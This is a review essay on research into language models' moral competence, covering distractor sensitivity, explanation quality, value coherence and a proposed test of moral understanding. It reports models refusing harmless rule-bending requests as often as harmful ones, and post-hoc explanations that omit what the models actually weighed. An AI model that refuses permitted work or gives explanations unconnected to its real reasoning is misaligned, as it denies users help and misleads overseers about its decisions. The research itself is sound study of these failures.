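In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five dimensions: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. They asked members of the public and six models to do all five for short stories. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each dimension.

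The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas, such as the case of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his wife. No model did significantly worse than people on any dimension. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features. Its score implies that raters would prefer its answer to the human one 58 per cent of the time. However, these dilemmas may have been in the models' training data, and the people who wrote them had already left out nearly everything irrelevant.

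In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 new stories, removing morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. In one, which never mentions neglect, Ethan visits a home that may adopt a rescue cat. It is a warm day and a train goes by. Boxes cover the floors, and three thin children in clothes with holes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

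This time, three models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one 41 per cent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45 per cent and DeepSeek's 47 per cent. The other three did not differ significantly from people at this task. None of the six differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

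For each story, the researchers chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. This favored the humans in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second. But the two sets of stories differed in many ways, so comparing the results can't show how much of the drop was due to the irrelevant details.

Such details seem to affect newer models less. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 computer-generated stories, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details, an emotional anecdote or an unrelated chat. The distractions often changed how many relevant features a model listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning.

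This test measures consistency, so a model that overlooked the children in Ethan's story both times would pass. The stories may also have made the task easier, because the researchers kept only those that scored at least as high for moral as for non-moral vocabulary and favored the clearest examples. The 2025 stories, by contrast, avoided moral vocabulary. The newer result therefore shows that models can ignore noise around a moral problem, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a problem not described in moral terms.

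A model can also list the same features both times and still change its verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short anecdotes, some about unpleasant things such as a foul smell, before moral questions. After an unpleasant anecdote, Gemma 3 4B was 48 percentage points more likely to call an everyday act wrong. Three of the four models in the main tests had only three or four billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in the best current models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the answers from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

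### Giving reasons and having them

Current models write good moral explanations. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for marking analyses of moral dilemmas, and the best models' analyses scored 60 to 70 per cent. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to the wording and coverage of the criteria. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar reports that models scored as high as 89 per cent when they were given the philosophers' task of writing marking criteria.

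Some of this ability may be memory. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave models either the premises or the conclusion of arguments from encyclopedia articles on moral theories, along with the source text, and asked them to supply the missing part. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score from 0.51 to 0.66, so the low scores were partly due to the format. When the models had to supply the conclusion, removing the source text barely lowered their scores and often raised them. They apparently knew these well-known arguments already, so the test is a poor measure of whether they could work out a new one.

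A good explanation may also have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. A MINT Lab overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes a study by Samway and colleagues of more than 50 models and 640 trolley problems. When the models reasoned before answering, they appealed more to duties. When they explained an answer afterwards, they appealed more to consequences. At least some of the later explanations therefore seem to leave out what the models considered beforehand. (If Haidt is right, people often do this too.)

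In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. About half asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts were actually based on those justifications. This gap helps explain why experts disagree about how far models have come. Lazar considers moral reasoning about single written cases "either solved or solvable", while May denies that current models are competent. Lazar's evidence mostly concerns the quality of the answers, whereas May's standard also depends on the process that produced them.

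### Handling new cases

Applying a norm to a new case means changing the verdict when a relevant detail changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested this in 22 post-trained models with dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the hostages the decision-maker's own family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

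The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted most when the victims were family or friends (12 points) and least when the question spelled out the benefits (8 points), whereas most models' answers shifted most in response to the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers as people did. This shows that a model can match people's verdicts on familiar cases without following the same principles. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since perhaps family ties should count for less.

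Lazar's group tested whether models' preferences were coherent. They wrote sets of seven statements in which some good feature increased step by step, and repeatedly asked models to choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the more of the good feature it describes. The base model GLM 4.5 scored 10 per cent for coherence, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for the best models.

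Lazar suggests that a base model combines the preferences of billions of possible characters, and that post-training makes one of them dominant. But combining characters would not by itself make the preferences incoherent. If every character preferred saving ten lives to five, the mixture would too. The base model's low score could instead come from trouble with the question format, or from random variation, since the researchers collected only 20 answers per comparison. The score is therefore weak evidence that prediction alone can't teach coherent values.

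### Rules that deserve obedience, and criticism

Earlier experiments found that some post-trained models distinguish what is likely to happen from what should happen. Someone who understands norms should also be able to tell whether an existing rule deserves obedience. Lazar and two colleagues asked models to help people get around rules that were absurd, unjust or imposed without authority, in cases where helping would do no harm. They also included requests that a model would be right to refuse.

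OpenAI's models refused the harmless and the harmful requests at almost the same high rate. Grok helped with the harmless requests but also with many harmful ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two better, though they also refused too often. Lazar blames post-training that teaches models to obey rules themselves, and thinks this carries over to the advice they give. If so, the failure is weak evidence about what the models learned from prediction.

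There is less evidence on whether models can revise a norm for good reasons. In the earlier experiment on pressure, models gave in on moral questions about as often to wrong suggestions as to right ones. The MINT Lab overview describes a study by Yuan and colleagues in which models preferred truth to loyalty 93 per cent of the time and kept such preferences even when the question specified bad consequences. Neither giving in to pressure nor holding to a norm whatever the consequences counts as revising it. To show understanding, a model would have to change its mind in response to good objections more often than bad ones, and then apply the change to related cases.

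### Stated values and choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models state with the values their choices express. Ten models filled in a questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then answered questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit by choosing one of four actions that expressed different values. The correlation between stated values and choices averaged only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took a shorter version.

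The gap may have a cause other than hypocrisy. All ten models made almost identical choices, which also correlated at 0.99 with the average of people's choices. This suggests that some values suited the situations better than others. For example, a person deep in debt may need cautious advice even from someone who generally values adventure. Choosing an option on a test is also very different from acting.

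In a second experiment, four models had to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and were right 89 per cent of the time on average. They did slightly worse when asked to answer as a person who held that value. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, when Gemini answered as a person who valued achievement. Huang and colleagues call this decline "role-play resistance", but a realistic character who values achievement would sometimes put something else first.

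*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) examines the dialogues models write rather than the options they pick. Across 4,941 scenarios, the dialogues often failed to match the models' stated values, even after explicit reasoning. Better moral reasoning may therefore not be enough to close the gap.

### Morality as a structure of talk

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that models grasp morality even before post-training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

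1. A value such as fairness is a social object, which gets its content from how people in a society use it and connect it with other things, such as effort, reward and impartiality.
2. What people write contains most of these connections.
3. A model that learns from enough text reproduces them.
4. So such a model grasps fairness "in concept".

Pock and colleagues even count a model's lack of a body as an advantage, because a body ties each person to one point of view, whereas a model can represent that of a whole society. They see post-training as a loss because it replaces many people's understanding of fairness with that of a few developers.

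Moral realists would reject premise 1 because they think a whole society can be wrong about what is fair. Premise 2 is only partly true. Pock and colleagues acknowledge that cultures with strong oral traditions may leave little trace in the training text.

Another objection is that a model can map a moral practice without taking part in it. People who take part make demands, offer excuses, accept blame and change one another's minds. Pock and colleagues concede that models have no intentions and give no context priority over others. Representing every position on euthanasia does not amount to taking one. They also note that a model learns during training and speaks afterwards, while people learn as they speak. A child who shouts "That's unfair!", for example, learns from the response whether the complaint was justified.

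But taking part doesn't seem necessary for every kind of understanding, since an anthropologist can grasp the point of a norm without accepting it. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a base model endorses norms or is guided by them than against the claim that it represents them. An assistant is a less clear case, because it gives advice, receives criticism and apologises, although it usually loses nothing by apologising.

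### How to test for understanding

A test that distinguishes understanding from imitation would have to use situations that the model has not read about and that aren't presented as moral problems. For example, researchers could give a model a month of a landlord's emails and ask it to schedule repairs. One email would include a passing mention that a flat has had no heating since Tuesday and that the tenant has a newborn baby. The researchers would check whether the model moves this repair up the list without anyone mentioning ethics.

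They could then change one detail at a time. The tenant's name and the colour of the front door should make no difference, but moving the story from January to July should. A simple score would be

D = average change after relevant edits − average change after irrelevant edits

where only changes in the right direction count in the first term. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. So does one whose priorities shift just as much when the door changes colour. With 20 details that can each take two forms, there are more than a million versions of the story, far too many for a model to have memorised the answers.

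Researchers could test the model's explanations by asking why the repair is urgent and then removing the reason given from the scenario. If that reason is the risk to the baby, the model should rate the repair as less urgent in a version without the baby. If the rating stays the same, the baby was probably not the reason, unless another reason was enough by itself. Researchers with access to the hidden states could also alter the model's representation of the baby, as others did with the representations of discs in Othello-GPT.

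A test of revision would need pairs of objections that match in length and confidence, with only one sound objection in each pair. For example, one might say that cold is also dangerous for elderly tenants, and the other that tenants with red doors should come first. A model that understands the norm should accept only the point about elderly tenants, and then apply it to other buildings. To check whether the model can distinguish reported norms from endorsed ones, researchers could invent a town whose landlords ignore complaints from newcomers, and ask the model both what those landlords would do and what they ought to do.

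These tests would show what prediction contributes only if researchers also ran them on base models, with a few worked examples from an unrelated field to show the format. People should take the same tests, because they also overlook things and invent reasons afterwards. Someone still has to decide which details are morally relevant, and reasonable people will disagree about harder cases than a freezing baby. The test of explanations partly avoids this problem because it compares a model's verdicts with the reasons the model gave.
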